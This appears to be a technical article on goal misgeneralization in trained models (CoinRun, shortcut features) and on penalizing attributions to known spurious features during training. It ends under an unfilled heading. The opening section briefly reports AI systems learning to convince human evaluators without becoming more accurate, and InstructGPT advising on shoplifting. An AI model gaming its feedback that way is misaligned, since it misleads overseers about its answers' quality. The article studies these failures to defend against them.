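# Penalizing Reliance on Known Spurious Features During Training as a Defense Against Goal Misgeneralization

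## Why correct training signals can leave a model's goal undecided

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained machine learning system stays competent in new situations but pursues an unintended objective, even though its training signal was correct. Training adjusts a model until it scores well on the examples its designers supply. In supervised learning, the score comes from labels, such as the name of the animal in a photograph. In reinforcement learning, it comes from a reward, a number that an agent (a system acting in an environment) receives for its actions. Either way, the score covers only the situations that occur in training. If two objectives earn the same score in those situations, the score does not favor either one, and the difference between them may show only after deployment.

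Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) gave the first explicit demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on simple video games and then changed the games slightly. They described agents that earned little reward after the change because they kept acting capably toward something else. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They define a model as having misgeneralized its goal when it is still capable of the intended task in a new setting, but its behavior there fits a different task. They provisionally count a model as capable if a little further tuning would get it to do the intended task well. Neither definition requires the model to contain an explicit goal. Attributing a goal to it is a way of describing its behavior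 that helps predict what it will do next. A proxy objective is an unintended objective that earns the same reward as the intended one in training but diverges from it later.

A wrongly specified reward is a different problem from goal misgeneralization, although the results can look alike. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates it with an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate. The feedback rewarded this behavior. Koch and colleagues offer a simple test for distinguishing the two problems. A model that exploits a bad reward scores highly on that reward, while a model that has misgeneralized its goal scores poorly on its training reward once conditions change.

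The test's reliability depends on how well we know the reward. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human preferences, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Its tuning may have included few harmful questions, so that it learned to be informative whatever the question, which would be goal misgeneralization. But the people rating its answers were told to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they may have preferred such answers, in which case the reward was at fault. Shah and colleagues don't decide between the two explanations.

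### The CoinRun experiment

The standard example is CoinRun, a platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well agents perform on levels they have not seen. The agent starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right. There are stationary and moving obstacles in between, and hitting one ends the level. Only collecting the coin earns a reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent can train on a practically unlimited supply and cannot succeed by memorizing a few routes.

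Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps, then tested it on levels with the coin in random but reachable places. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, picking the coin up only when it happened to run into it. It had kept its skills but used them for the proxy objective of reaching the right-hand end.

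How often does such an agent get the coin anyway? Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and counted: 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. That sounds like partial success until one sees their baseline, a script that cycles at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right and down. The script got the coin in 55.50% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues think that the remaining 3.63 percentage points may come entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level they found it jumping against the right wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it. (Their figures do not line up with those of Koch and colleagues, who used a different baseline.)

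Moving the coin in a small share of training levels makes the agent much less likely to skip it. Koch and colleagues trained more agents with the coin in a random place in 2, 3, 6 or 11% of levels. As this percentage rose, the agents finished the level without the coin in a smaller share of test runs. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) interpret this result as showing that 2% is enough to prevent the failure in CoinRun. In two of their own three maze games, ordinary training kept producing the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels distinguished the two goals; in the third, about 1% was enough. The variation doesn't need to cover every case. When Shah and colleagues trained agents with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level, the agents later collected coins placed anywhere.

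The original training had no levels in which running right and getting the coin required different actions. The results rule out an inadequate reward or an inability to learn coin-seeking as the explanation, since the same kind of agent learned to seek coins from the same reward once the levels varied.

### Underspecification

This is called underspecification. Several solutions reach the same training loss (the error that training tries to reduce) and differ only under distribution shift, when later situations differ from those seen in training. Shah and colleagues give a small example with no neural network. An assistant books flights for a user, Alice, and has to infer her preferences from two past choices. It scores each flight by weighting cost, number of stops and whether the flight is at night. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, stops most of all. The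 assistant instead learns 1, −5 and 2, so it gives higher scores to expensive flights and night flights.

| Past choice | Flight (cost, stops, time) | Score under Alice's weights | Score under learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, nonstop, night (Alice's pick) | −10 | 9 |
| 1 | 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| 1 | 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| 2 | 8, nonstop, night (Alice's pick) | −11 | 10 |
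| 2 | 5, one stop, night | −13 | 2 |
| 2 | 7, one stop, day | −12 | 2 |

Both sets of weights rank Alice's pick first in both of her past choices. But they rank a cheap daytime nonstop flight and an expensive nonstop night flight differently, and the assistant books the one she likes less. To learn which weights are right, the assistant needs to see Alice choose between two nonstop flights, because more data like her past choices would fit both sets equally well.

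Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a version of this idea for agents. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy (rule for acting) that is optimal for the proxy objective is also optimal for the true one. Such a level never provides a training signal against the proxy. Suppose a fraction α of the training levels does distinguish the two objectives, and scale the return, the total reward in a level, to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average shortfall is at most α. In practice, training stops short of the optimum. If it stops within ε of the optimum and α ≤ ε, it could produce the proxy-seeking policy. In the original CoinRun, α is zero, so even perfect optimization would not exclude that policy.

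The theorem shows that the wrong goal is possible, but not that it is likely. Which solution training finds depends on chance, such as the network's random starting values, and on inductive biases, meaning the kinds of solution that a given architecture and training method tend to reach first. Koch and colleagues suspect that the CoinRun agent learned to run right rather than seek the coin because running right is such a simple pattern of action. They also trained an agent to reach a yellow gem in a maze and then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It nearly always went to the star, although nothing in its training had made color matter more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) uses maze experiments to trace such choices to whichever features are most salient to the network.

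### Encoding a feature and relying on it

Research on image classifiers describes the same problem in terms of core and spurious features. A core feature is the one the designer wants the model to use. A spurious feature, or shortcut, predicts the label or reward in training but not reliably elsewhere. One case that Shah and colleagues collect is a classifier meant to tell wolves from huskies. All its training photographs of wolves had snow in them, and it labeled any photograph with snow in it "wolf." The animal was the core feature and the snow was the spurious one. In CoinRun, the coin is the core feature and position at the right-hand end is the spurious one.

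A model can encode a feature without relying on it. It encodes a feature if one could read the feature off its internal activations, the numbers that its layers pass along. It relies on the feature to the degree that its output would change if only that feature changed. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that screens résumés. The model may well encode an applicant's gender, which is hard to avoid when reading a résumé, but its score should stay the same when only the gender is different. A rule against reliance is therefore weaker than a rule against encoding, but it still covers the behavior that matters.

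Experiments with the CoinRun agent show how to test directly whether a model relies on a feature. Shah and colleagues trained an agent with the coin always at the end of the level, then tested it on levels where the coin had been moved. Making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's reward, so it had not been relying on seeing the coin, even when it collected one. Koch and colleagues tested the agent's critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, on 950 images with and without a coin. The estimate was much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

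The agent may not have encoded the coin at all. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained two helper policies to decide when a CoinRun agent should hand control to an expert. The helper that saw the screen called the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The other helper saw only the agent's internal features, and it called the expert less often with a coin present (6.1%) than without one (13.4%). Trinh and colleagues conclude that the features probably do not capture the coin. The evidence is indirect, because the second helper had learned to ask for help near ledges, which worked well enough that it may not have needed a coin signal even if the features contained one. If they are right, making such an agent ignore its position would not be enough. Training would also have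 to teach it to represent the coin.

### The proposed defense and what it assumes

One proposed defense measures how much the model's output depends on a feature the designer has marked as spurious, and adds that amount to the training loss. Among solutions that fit the training data equally well, one that relies least on the spurious feature then has the lowest total loss. The measurement is usually an attribution, a number for how much a feature contributed to an output, and the added term is called an attribution penalty. Fel and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, describe the penalty as supplying the part of the specification that the task leaves out. This defense works only if three conditions hold.

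Penalizing a spurious feature requires someone to name it before or during training, but some proxies are visible only in hindsight. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learns to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, then keeps booking restaurants when she would rather have a video call. Few designers would have thought to list "meetings happen in restaurants" as a feature to guard against. Even when the feature is known, it may be simpler to collect counterexamples. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a few percent of levels was an easy and effective fix. A penalty is more clearly useful under perfect confounding, where the spurious feature agrees with the label in every training example and counterexamples are missing or too hard to get. The method that Abdel Sadek and colleagues favor doesn't require knowing the proxy, but it does require training situations where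 the proxy fails and the reward is reliable.

Penalizing reliance on a feature requires measuring that reliance, and the CoinRun critic shows that this can be difficult. Koch and colleagues computed attribution maps for the critic, using the gradient of its value estimate with respect to the pixels. The maps highlighted the end wall and occasionally the coin, so the researchers could not rule out from the maps alone that the coin mattered somewhat. Comparing images with and without a coin gave a much clearer answer. The result also depends on which output is measured. The critic assigned the highest value to standing at the end wall, yet when the researchers made that wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. A penalty on the critic's reliance on the wall would have targeted a slightly different proxy from the one that governed the agent's movements.

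Once a measurement of the model's reliance on a feature is part of the loss, training can lower that measurement without making the model stop using the feature. Fel and colleagues therefore evaluate behavior separately from the penalty, because a lower penalty does not establish that the unwanted behavior has gone.

Most of the evidence on all three points comes from classifiers, so applying it to goals needs an argument. Shah and colleagues provide part of one by counting classifier shortcuts as goal misgeneralization, with "detect snow" as the goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider the two similar but see a difference in emphasis, because an agent learns a shortcut reward function, which it can pursue through a long series of actions in places it has never seen. Snow is visible in the image, so a penalty can target the part that shows it, but the CoinRun agent's proxy was a tendency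 to move right, and it is less obvious which part of the input a penalty on that tendency should target.

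## How a penalty on input attributions works

When a spurious feature occupies a known part of the input, as snow does in a photograph, a penalty can target that part directly. A simple case is a linear model that is trained to predict x and outputs w₁x + w₂s, where x is the core feature, s is the spurious feature, and w₁ and w₂ are learned weights. In every training example, s equals 3x, so the two features are perfectly confounded. Any weights for which w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 fit the training data exactly, including (1, 0), which ignores the spurious feature, and (0, ⅓), which uses only the spurious feature.

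Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes the weights step by step in whichever direction reduces the loss fastest. Since s = 3x in training, each step changes w₂ three times as much as w₁. Starting from zero, the weights reach (0.1, 0.3) and stay there because the error is zero. The core feature contributes 0.1x to the output and the spurious feature contributes 0.3 × 3x = 0.9x, or 90% of the prediction. If the spurious feature later reverses its sign, so that s = −3x, the output becomes 0.1x − 0.9x = −0.8x, which always has the wrong sign.

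The spurious feature dominates only because its values are larger. If s were equal to x, each feature would supply half of the prediction, and if s were 10x, the spurious feature would supply 99%. Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of the squared weights, would not help, because (0.1, 0.3) already has the smallest such sum among all the perfect fits.

Penalizing only the spurious feature does help. If s changes by one unit while x stays fixed, the output changes by w₂, so w₂ measures the model's reliance on s. Suppose the designer adds λw₂² to the training loss, where λ is any positive number. The penalty is zero only when w₂ is 0, and the model then fits the data only if w₁ is 1, so (1, 0) is the only solution with zero total loss. This method doesn't require any training examples in which the two features disagree.

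### The loss in *Right for the Right Reasons*

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, applied this kind of penalty to neural networks. In a neural network, an input's influence passes through many weights and can differ from one example to the next, so there is no single w₂ to shrink. Ross and colleagues used the input gradient instead, which is the rate at which the output changes as each number in the input changes slightly. Leaving out a small weight-decay term, their loss is:

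−Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log pₙₖ + λ Σₙ Σᵢ (Aₙᵢ · ∂/∂xₙᵢ Σₖ log pₙₖ)²

Here n runs over the training examples, k over the classes and i over the input entries, such as pixels. The part before the plus sign is the ordinary classification loss. It is large when the model gives a low probability p to the correct class, for which y is 1. In the mask A, Aₙᵢ is 1 if entry i should be irrelevant to example n, and 0 otherwise.

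To compute the penalty for one example, the training program sums the log probabilities that the model gives to all the classes. It then differentiates this sum with respect to every input entry and multiplies the derivatives by the mask, so that only the marked entries count. Finally, it squares the masked derivatives, so that positive and negative influences are penalized equally, and adds up the squares. The weight λ sets how much the penalty matters relative to getting the labels right.

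The penalty needs the logarithms because probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their plain sum would be zero whatever the model relied on. With two classes, let z be the difference between the two raw scores that the network turns into probabilities, and let p be the probability of one of the classes. The gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of z. This nearly vanishes when the model is confident, so penalizing it would do little to discourage confident reliance on a shortcut. The gradient of the summed logarithms is (1 − 2p) times the gradient of z. It keeps almost its full size when the model is confident, but it falls to zero when p is exactly one half, however much the model relies on the marked input. Ross and colleagues chose the logarithmic form because it performed best in practice, and found that summing over classes was slightly more stable than using only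 the predicted class.

They also considered requiring large gradients on the relevant inputs. But even a good model should have small gradients there when an example is far from the boundary between classes, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradients should be. It is easier to specify that a gradient should be near zero.

The model still receives the whole input, including the entries marked in the mask. Ross and colleagues preferred this to deleting the marked entries because human annotations can be imprecise, and a penalty lets the model keep using a wrongly marked entry if it is useful enough. Training can also include examples without annotations. Their mask entries are all 0, so they add nothing to the penalty.

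Training on this loss requires a second differentiation. In the two-feature model, differentiating the output with respect to s gives w₂. Differentiating the penalty w₂² with respect to w₂ then gives 2w₂, which gradient descent uses to update the weight. In a neural network, the derivative with respect to the input depends on weights in every layer, so the program has to record how it computed that derivative and then differentiate through the computation with respect to the weights.

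### What the first experiments found

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on small networks with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. For Decoy MNIST, they took a standard collection of handwritten digits and put a small gray square in a random corner of each image. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The network had scored 96% on test images without squares. With the squares added, it scored 99.6% on the training images but only 55% on the test images. When they trained it with the penalty, using a mask to mark the squares, its test accuracy returned to 96%.

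Another dataset, Iris-Cancer, joined four measurements of flowers to 30 measurements of breast tumors, so that either group could help predict the label. A network trained without the penalty averaged 92% accuracy over 350 random splits of the data, but its accuracy fell to 81% when the researchers removed the flower measurements from the test examples. A network penalized during training for relying on the flower measurements scored almost the same with and without them.

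The third test used 5 × 5 pixel images that either of two rules could classify perfectly. In one class, the four corners had the same color and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colors. In the other class, neither was true. Without a penalty, the network learned the corner rule every time, whatever its random starting weights. With a penalty on the corners, it learned the top-row rule instead. This is evidence of an inductive bias toward the corner rule, because the network could learn the top-row rule but never did so in ordinary training.

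The switch took about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the dataset, but only 50 when every training batch contained annotated images. With a mask that marked every pixel except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 labeled examples, compared with almost 10,000 without a mask.

Ross and colleagues also tried training without a human-made mask. They trained a network, marked the inputs with the largest gradients, and trained a new network with a penalty on those inputs. On Decoy MNIST, one round recovered the normal test accuracy, but after several rounds some networks relied on the squares again. The procedure produces models that rely on different features, and a person still has to decide which model relies on the right ones.

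Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) reproduced the Decoy MNIST result in *Interpretations are Useful* using a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters. The gradient penalty raised the network's test accuracy from 60.1% to 99.0%. They note that the task is relatively simple, because the squares always sit in the corners and are not entangled with any other feature. A mask can therefore cover the squares without covering the digit.

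They also tested a case where no mask can do this, because color and shape occupy the same pixels. In their ColorMNIST data, each digit had its own color in training, and the colors were inverted in the test images. An unpenalized network scored 0.2% on the test images, far below the 10% expected from random guessing, and adding the gradient penalty did not change the score. The comparison suggests that a penalty on individual inputs works best when the spurious feature and the feature the network should learn are in different inputs.

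### Penalizing something other than the summed gradient

Later methods kept the mask but changed what the penalty measures. *GradMask* (Simpson, Dutil and colleagues, 2019) adapts the method to medical scans. Its mask marks everything outside the lesion, so the designer doesn't have to name each spurious feature but must know where the relevant evidence lies. Its preferred penalty uses the gradient of the absolute difference between the "healthy" and "unhealthy" scores. Simpson, Dutil and colleagues reasoned that a part of the image that raises both scores equally doesn't affect the diagnosis, so it needn't be penalized. In the notation above, GradMask penalizes the gradient of z directly, without the factor (1 − 2p), so the penalty doesn't shrink when predictions are uncertain.

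Simpson and colleagues measured AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, over 20 runs with at most 128 training samples. With the penalty, AUC rose slightly for liver scans (0.809 to 0.836), pancreatic tumors (0.776 to 0.783) and heart scans (0.864 to 0.877), but fell for brain tumors (0.826 to 0.798). Every change except the one for brain tumors was smaller than the standard deviation of the unpenalized runs. The scans had no planted shortcut, so the experiment is better evidence about overfitting on small datasets than about removing a known spurious feature.

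Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, planted a spurious feature in synthetic images. Each image contained one or two crosses, and the network had to tell which. The position of a small box always indicated the answer in training, but the relationship was reversed in validation. An ordinary network learned to rely on the box and had a validation AUC of 0, meaning that it ranked every pair of one-cross and two-cross images the wrong way round. GradMask and the penalty of Ross and colleagues both stopped the network from relying on the box, but training was unstable and never reached the best possible performance.

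Viviano and colleagues had more success on this task with ActDiff, which shuffles the pixels outside the relevant region and penalizes the distance between the activations that the original and shuffled images produce at a chosen layer. This comes closer to the definition of reliance because it measures how the activations change when the irrelevant pixels actually change. It also needs no gradient with respect to the input.

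Rieger and colleagues replaced the gradient with contextual decomposition, which splits a network's output into the part that comes from a chosen group of inputs and the part that comes from everything else. The method makes this split at the first layer and carries both parts through each later layer to the output. The penalty is the absolute difference between the chosen group's part and a target value, normally zero. For the two-feature model with weights (0.1, 0.3), contextual decomposition would attribute 0.9x to the spurious feature, which is its contribution to the output. The input gradient is only 0.3, and it would change if someone recorded the feature in different units.

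Contextual decomposition scores groups of inputs, so it can score a single pixel separately from a combination of pixels. On ColorMNIST, Rieger and colleagues penalized the contributions of single pixels, which carry color but no shape. Test accuracy rose from 0.2% to only 31.0%, but the other penalties they tried did no better than chance.

They then tested the penalties on photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign images contained colored patches, and none of the malignant ones did. On test images without patches, an unpenalized network had an F1 score of 0.56, a measure that combines the share of cancers a classifier finds with the share of its cancer diagnoses that are correct. The contextual decomposition penalty raised the score to 0.61, but leaving out the training images with patches gave 0.59, so most of the benefit was available without a penalty. The gradient penalty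 lowered the score to 0.46. This result may understate how well the gradient penalty can work, because memory limits forced the researchers to use small batches and prevented a wider search for good settings.

Zhang, Williams and Toni (2023), in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, penalized the network's internal activations directly. A convolutional network roughly preserves the layout of an image, so activity in the top-left of an internal layer mostly comes from the top-left of the image. Their method widens the mask slightly, because each filter also covers neighboring pixels, and then shrinks it to the size of each chosen layer. It adds up the activations in the marked area, averages over the layers, and adds the result to the loss.

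The activation penalty also reduces the input gradient indirectly. The networks use ReLU, a function that outputs zero for any negative input. Once the penalty pushes a unit's input below zero, small changes in the pixels no longer affect its output. On Decoy MNIST-style images with reassigned squares, accuracy was 97.9% with the activation penalty, 98.7% with the gradient penalty and 81.9% with no penalty.

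An activation penalty is stricter than necessary because it discourages the network from encoding the marked region at all, even if later layers would have ignored it. This is harmless when the region contains only a hospital's text label, but it could do harm when the region also contains something useful. The method also has no obvious way to handle a feature without a location, such as color or writing style.

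### Computation and annotation

The second differentiation is expensive. Rieger and colleagues explain that training with even the simplest gradient penalty more than doubles the memory needed, because the program has to store gradients as well as activations for every layer. Zhang and colleagues measured speed and memory on batches of 16 images for three common convolutional networks:

| Network | No penalty | Gradient penalty | Activation penalty |
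|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 12.1 steps/s, 4.4 GB | 2.6 steps/s, 9.7 GB | 11.8 steps/s, 4.4 GB |
| ResNet-18 | 38.5 steps/s, 2.5 GB | 12.5 steps/s, 3.2 GB | 36.7 steps/s, 2.5 GB |
| DenseNet-121 | 11.6 steps/s, 4.4 GB | 3.0 steps/s, 9.2 GB | 12.0 steps/s, 4.5 GB |

The gradient penalty made training three to five times slower, while the activation penalty barely slowed it. The difference adds up when researchers have to try many values of λ. For one larger network, the search took 50 hours of GPU time with the gradient penalty and 4 with the activation penalty.

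Contextual decomposition avoids the second differentiation too, but it has to carry two sets of numbers through the network. In a small test on Decoy MNIST by Rieger and colleagues, one pass through the training data took 4.7 seconds without a penalty, 11.2 with the gradient penalty and 17.1 with contextual decomposition, which also used the most memory. Contextual decomposition has an advantage when developers start from a trained network and adjust only the last layers, because the program can then skip the gradients of the earlier layers.

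Annotation can cost more than computing. If a shortcut appears in a different place in each image, each image needs its own mask, and in medicine an expert may have to draw it. Sometimes the masks can be made automatically. For the skin photographs, Rieger and colleagues divided each image into segments and marked those whose color differed substantially from what they took to be typical Caucasian skin, a rule that would need changing for patients with other skin colors. Zhang and colleagues trained a "teacher" network on a small set of clean images and marked the areas that it ignored.

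For text, a list of words may be enough to specify the spurious features. Rieger and colleagues altered movie reviews so that "she" appeared only in positive ones and "he" only in negative ones, then penalized the contribution of both words to the model's predictions. Accuracy on test sentences with these pronouns rose from 64.2% to 78.0%.

The penalty protects only against reliance on features that the mask marks. In the skin data, by a rough count, 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones showed a ruler or similar measure, since doctors often include one when they suspect cancer. The networks learned to use the ruler with or without the penalty on colored patches.

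### Choosing the weight of the penalty

In the two-feature model, the ideal solution is the same for every positive λ, but training may not reach it. Suppose the loss is the squared error, the average of x² is 1, and gradient descent uses a step size of 0.05. With λ = 0.01, the weights first go to almost exactly (0.1, 0.3). Reliance on the spurious feature then halves only about every 7,000 steps, so a short training run would leave most of it. With λ = 1, it halves about every 75 steps. If λ is above roughly 10.5, each step overshoots by more than the last and the weights grow without limit. A smaller step size would prevent this but slow down learning.

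In *Beyond Debiasing*, Blunk, Penzel and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test with a small neural network. They gave it nine input variables, any six of which contained all the information it needed, and used contextual decomposition to penalize reliance on three. The average error on new data was 0.002 at λ = 1, 0.029 at λ = 100 and 0.657 at λ = 10,000. Since the six unpenalized variables were enough, the network must have failed to learn from them when the error was high. Blunk and colleagues describe the method as very sensitive to λ.

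The choice becomes harder when the core feature predicts the training labels less accurately than the spurious one. Blunk and colleagues also used a version of colored digits in which shape gives the right label 75% of the time and color 80%. A model that ignores color therefore has lower training accuracy, and no value of λ makes both parts of the loss zero. Their best penalty, which measured the statistical dependence between color and prediction among images with the same label, raised test accuracy from 58% to 70%.

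Designers usually choose such a setting by trying several values and keeping the one that does best on validation data held back from training. But if the validation data contain the same shortcut, this method favors a λ too small to remove it. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by reassigning the shortcuts in their validation images. The best λ for both the gradient and activation penalties ranged from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ on the same set of chest X-rays, depending on the network. However, a designer who can make images with reassigned shortcuts could also train on them, as with the moved coins in CoinRun.

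Ross and colleagues suggest raising λ until the penalty and the classification loss are about equally large, a rule that needs no counterexamples. In their test, this gave the highest accuracy, and changing λ by a factor of ten made little difference. When λ was so large that the classification loss became negligible, the model did no better than random guessing. The rule still assumes that the gradient is a sound measure of reliance, but *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) reports that even in small convolutional networks, an imperceptible change to the irrelevant pixels can alter the gradient drastically.

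## When the attribution score misleads the penalty

The input gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes in a feature, so it can differ from a neural network's actual reliance on that feature by a factor of a thousand.

Suppose a spurious feature s is always 0 or 1 in the data, such as the absence or presence of a watermark, and a model's output contains the term sigmoid(20(s − 0.5)). The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and the factor of 20 makes the rise steep. Switching s from 0 to 1 takes the term from 0.00005 to 0.99995, a change of almost 1. But the curve is nearly flat at both ends, with a gradient of only about 0.0009. The gradient reaches 5 at s = 0.5, where there are no training examples. A linear term equal to s would change the output by almost the same amount, but its gradient would be 1 everywhere. Since the penalty squares the gradient, it would be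 about 1.2 million times larger for the linear term than for the sigmoid term.

Training can make this worse if the steepness is a trainable parameter k instead of a fixed 20. At k = 3, the gradient at the data is 0.45, and switching s changes the output by 0.64. At k = 10, the gradient is only 0.07, but switching s changes the output by 0.99. Above a steepness of about 3, the gradient at the data shrinks as k grows, so gradient descent on the penalty alone would increase k and make the model rely on s more. Below about 3, it would decrease k and make the model rely on s less. In this example, whether the penalty reduces reliance on s depends on how much the model already relies on it when the penalty starts to act.

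The logarithms in the loss of Ross and colleagues offset only the flattening at the network's final step, so they do not help when the curve is flat deeper inside the network. ReLU networks can have the same problem. For example, the function 2·ReLU(s − 0.25) − 2·ReLU(s − 0.75) equals 0 at s = 0 and 1 at s = 1, but its gradient is exactly zero at both points.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

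One response is to measure the gradient at more than one point. Integrated Gradients, a popular attribution method, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the total change in the feature. For the steep sigmoid with a baseline of s = 0, it gives the right answer of 0.9999 at s = 1.

But Integrated Gradients can fail when features interact. Suppose the core feature x and the spurious feature s are both 0 or both 1 in every training example, and the label equals x. A model that outputs s(2x − 1) fits these data perfectly. Along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), its gradient with respect to s rises from −1 to 1 and averages zero, so Integrated Gradients attributes the output entirely to x. A penalty on the attribution to s would be zero on every training example, although the model is wrong whenever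 the features disagree. For example, it outputs 0 instead of 1 when x is 1 and s is 0. The ordinary gradient with respect to s would reveal this reliance, since it is −1 or 1 at the training examples.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a whole family of methods has this kind of weakness. The family consists of attribution methods that are both complete and linear:

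- A method is complete if its attributions for all the features of an example add up to the model's output on that example minus its average output on the baseline.
- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, the attribution to a feature is the same as it would be if that feature's function were the whole model.

Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features.

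The theorem concerns a user who knows only the attributions and must choose between two hypotheses about how the output responds when one feature moves within a set distance of its current value, for example that the output stays constant or that it changes. Under each hypothesis, a decision rule has a lowest probability of being correct across the models that fit that hypothesis. The theorem shows that, for any decision rule, these two probabilities add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

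This requires two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and part of the baseline must lie outside the neighborhood around that value. Second, the model class must be rich enough to combine either behavior near the example with piecewise linear behavior elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition, but linear models do not, and attributions identify linear models' behavior correctly.

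The proof relies on completeness, which ties the attributions to the model's output at a baseline far from the example. One can therefore change the function around the baseline until the attribution takes any desired value, while leaving the function near the example unchanged. As a result, two models that behave in opposite ways near the example can have identical attributions.

This worst-case result rules out a guarantee across all such models, but attributions might still work better on the networks that training actually produces. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested, among other things, whether attributions could pick out the features whose changes made the output vary most. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on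 tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image result is less of a problem for penalties than it may seem, because each "feature" in that test was a single pixel, whereas a penalty usually covers a whole marked region.

The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient because the gradient is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to sufficiently small changes, but the sigmoid example shows that these changes may have to be very small.

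Their alternative is to run the model repeatedly with different values of the feature and see whether the output changes. If the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature, and the user tries n random values within a distance δ, the chance of detecting a change of at least ε is 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ, with no false alarms. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five evaluations give a 92% chance of detecting a dependence on one feature. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so reaching 90% for a watermark covering ten pixels takes roughly 20,000, which would be far too slow to repeat at every training step. But a designer who knows that the watermark is either present or absent needs only two evaluations, one with it and one without.

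### Attributions that follow the image

Researchers had doubts about attribution maps well before this theorem. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer. The second trains a network on shuffled labels, which it can only memorize. If the attribution map looks much the same under either change, it cannot be showing what the original network learned.

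Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during backpropagation, failed because its maps hardly changed when the weights were randomized. With Integrated Gradients, the signs of the attributions became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of a bird in the photograph remained visible through several more rounds of randomization. Adebayo and colleagues explain that the method multiplies gradients by input values, and the input values dominate the product. A penalty that squares attributions or takes their absolute values discards the signs, which were the part that responded most to the randomization.

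Passing these tests is only a minimum requirement. For example, the gradient of the steep sigmoid depends on the model's weights but still misses the model's reliance on s.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, used a planted shortcut to study what drives attributions. They made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the confounded version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the balanced version, it appeared on half of each, so it gave no information about the animal. The third version had no watermarks. They trained 25 convolutional networks on each version, one for each combination of five data splits and five random starting points.

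The networks trained on confounded images learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on similar test images but 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the animal. Networks trained on balanced images scored about 0.89 on both. If attributions reflected reliance on the watermark, they should have been clearly higher for the networks trained on confounded images.

Clark and colleagues applied five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP, to every test image with and without the watermark. They divided the average importance of the watermarked area by the average for the whole image. This ratio was typically around 1 without the watermark and around 2 with it, regardless of how the network had been trained. The presence of the watermark in the test image explained 45 to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the network had trained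 on confounded or balanced images explained only 2 or 3%. The watermark's importance was highest in the networks that had never seen one in training.

They also inverted the color encoding, so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels had low ones. The pictures contained the same information and the networks classified them about as well, but the watermark now lowered the importance that several methods assigned to the area it covered. Those methods were apparently responding to the size of the pixel values. This can happen with Integrated Gradients, for example, because with a baseline of zero, a pixel with a higher value gets a larger attribution for the same average gradient.

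However, a watermark can affect a network's output even when it carries no information about the label. A network trained on balanced images may need to detect the watermark to subtract it from the animal underneath, and a watermark that a network has never seen may disturb its predictions. Some of the importance in those two groups could therefore be real reliance. Such reliance doesn't explain why attributions barely distinguished the confounded networks from the balanced ones, even though only the confounded networks lost accuracy after the shift. Clark and colleagues used one type of architecture and each method's default settings, and they did not include the plain gradient among the five methods.

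### From diagnosis to training

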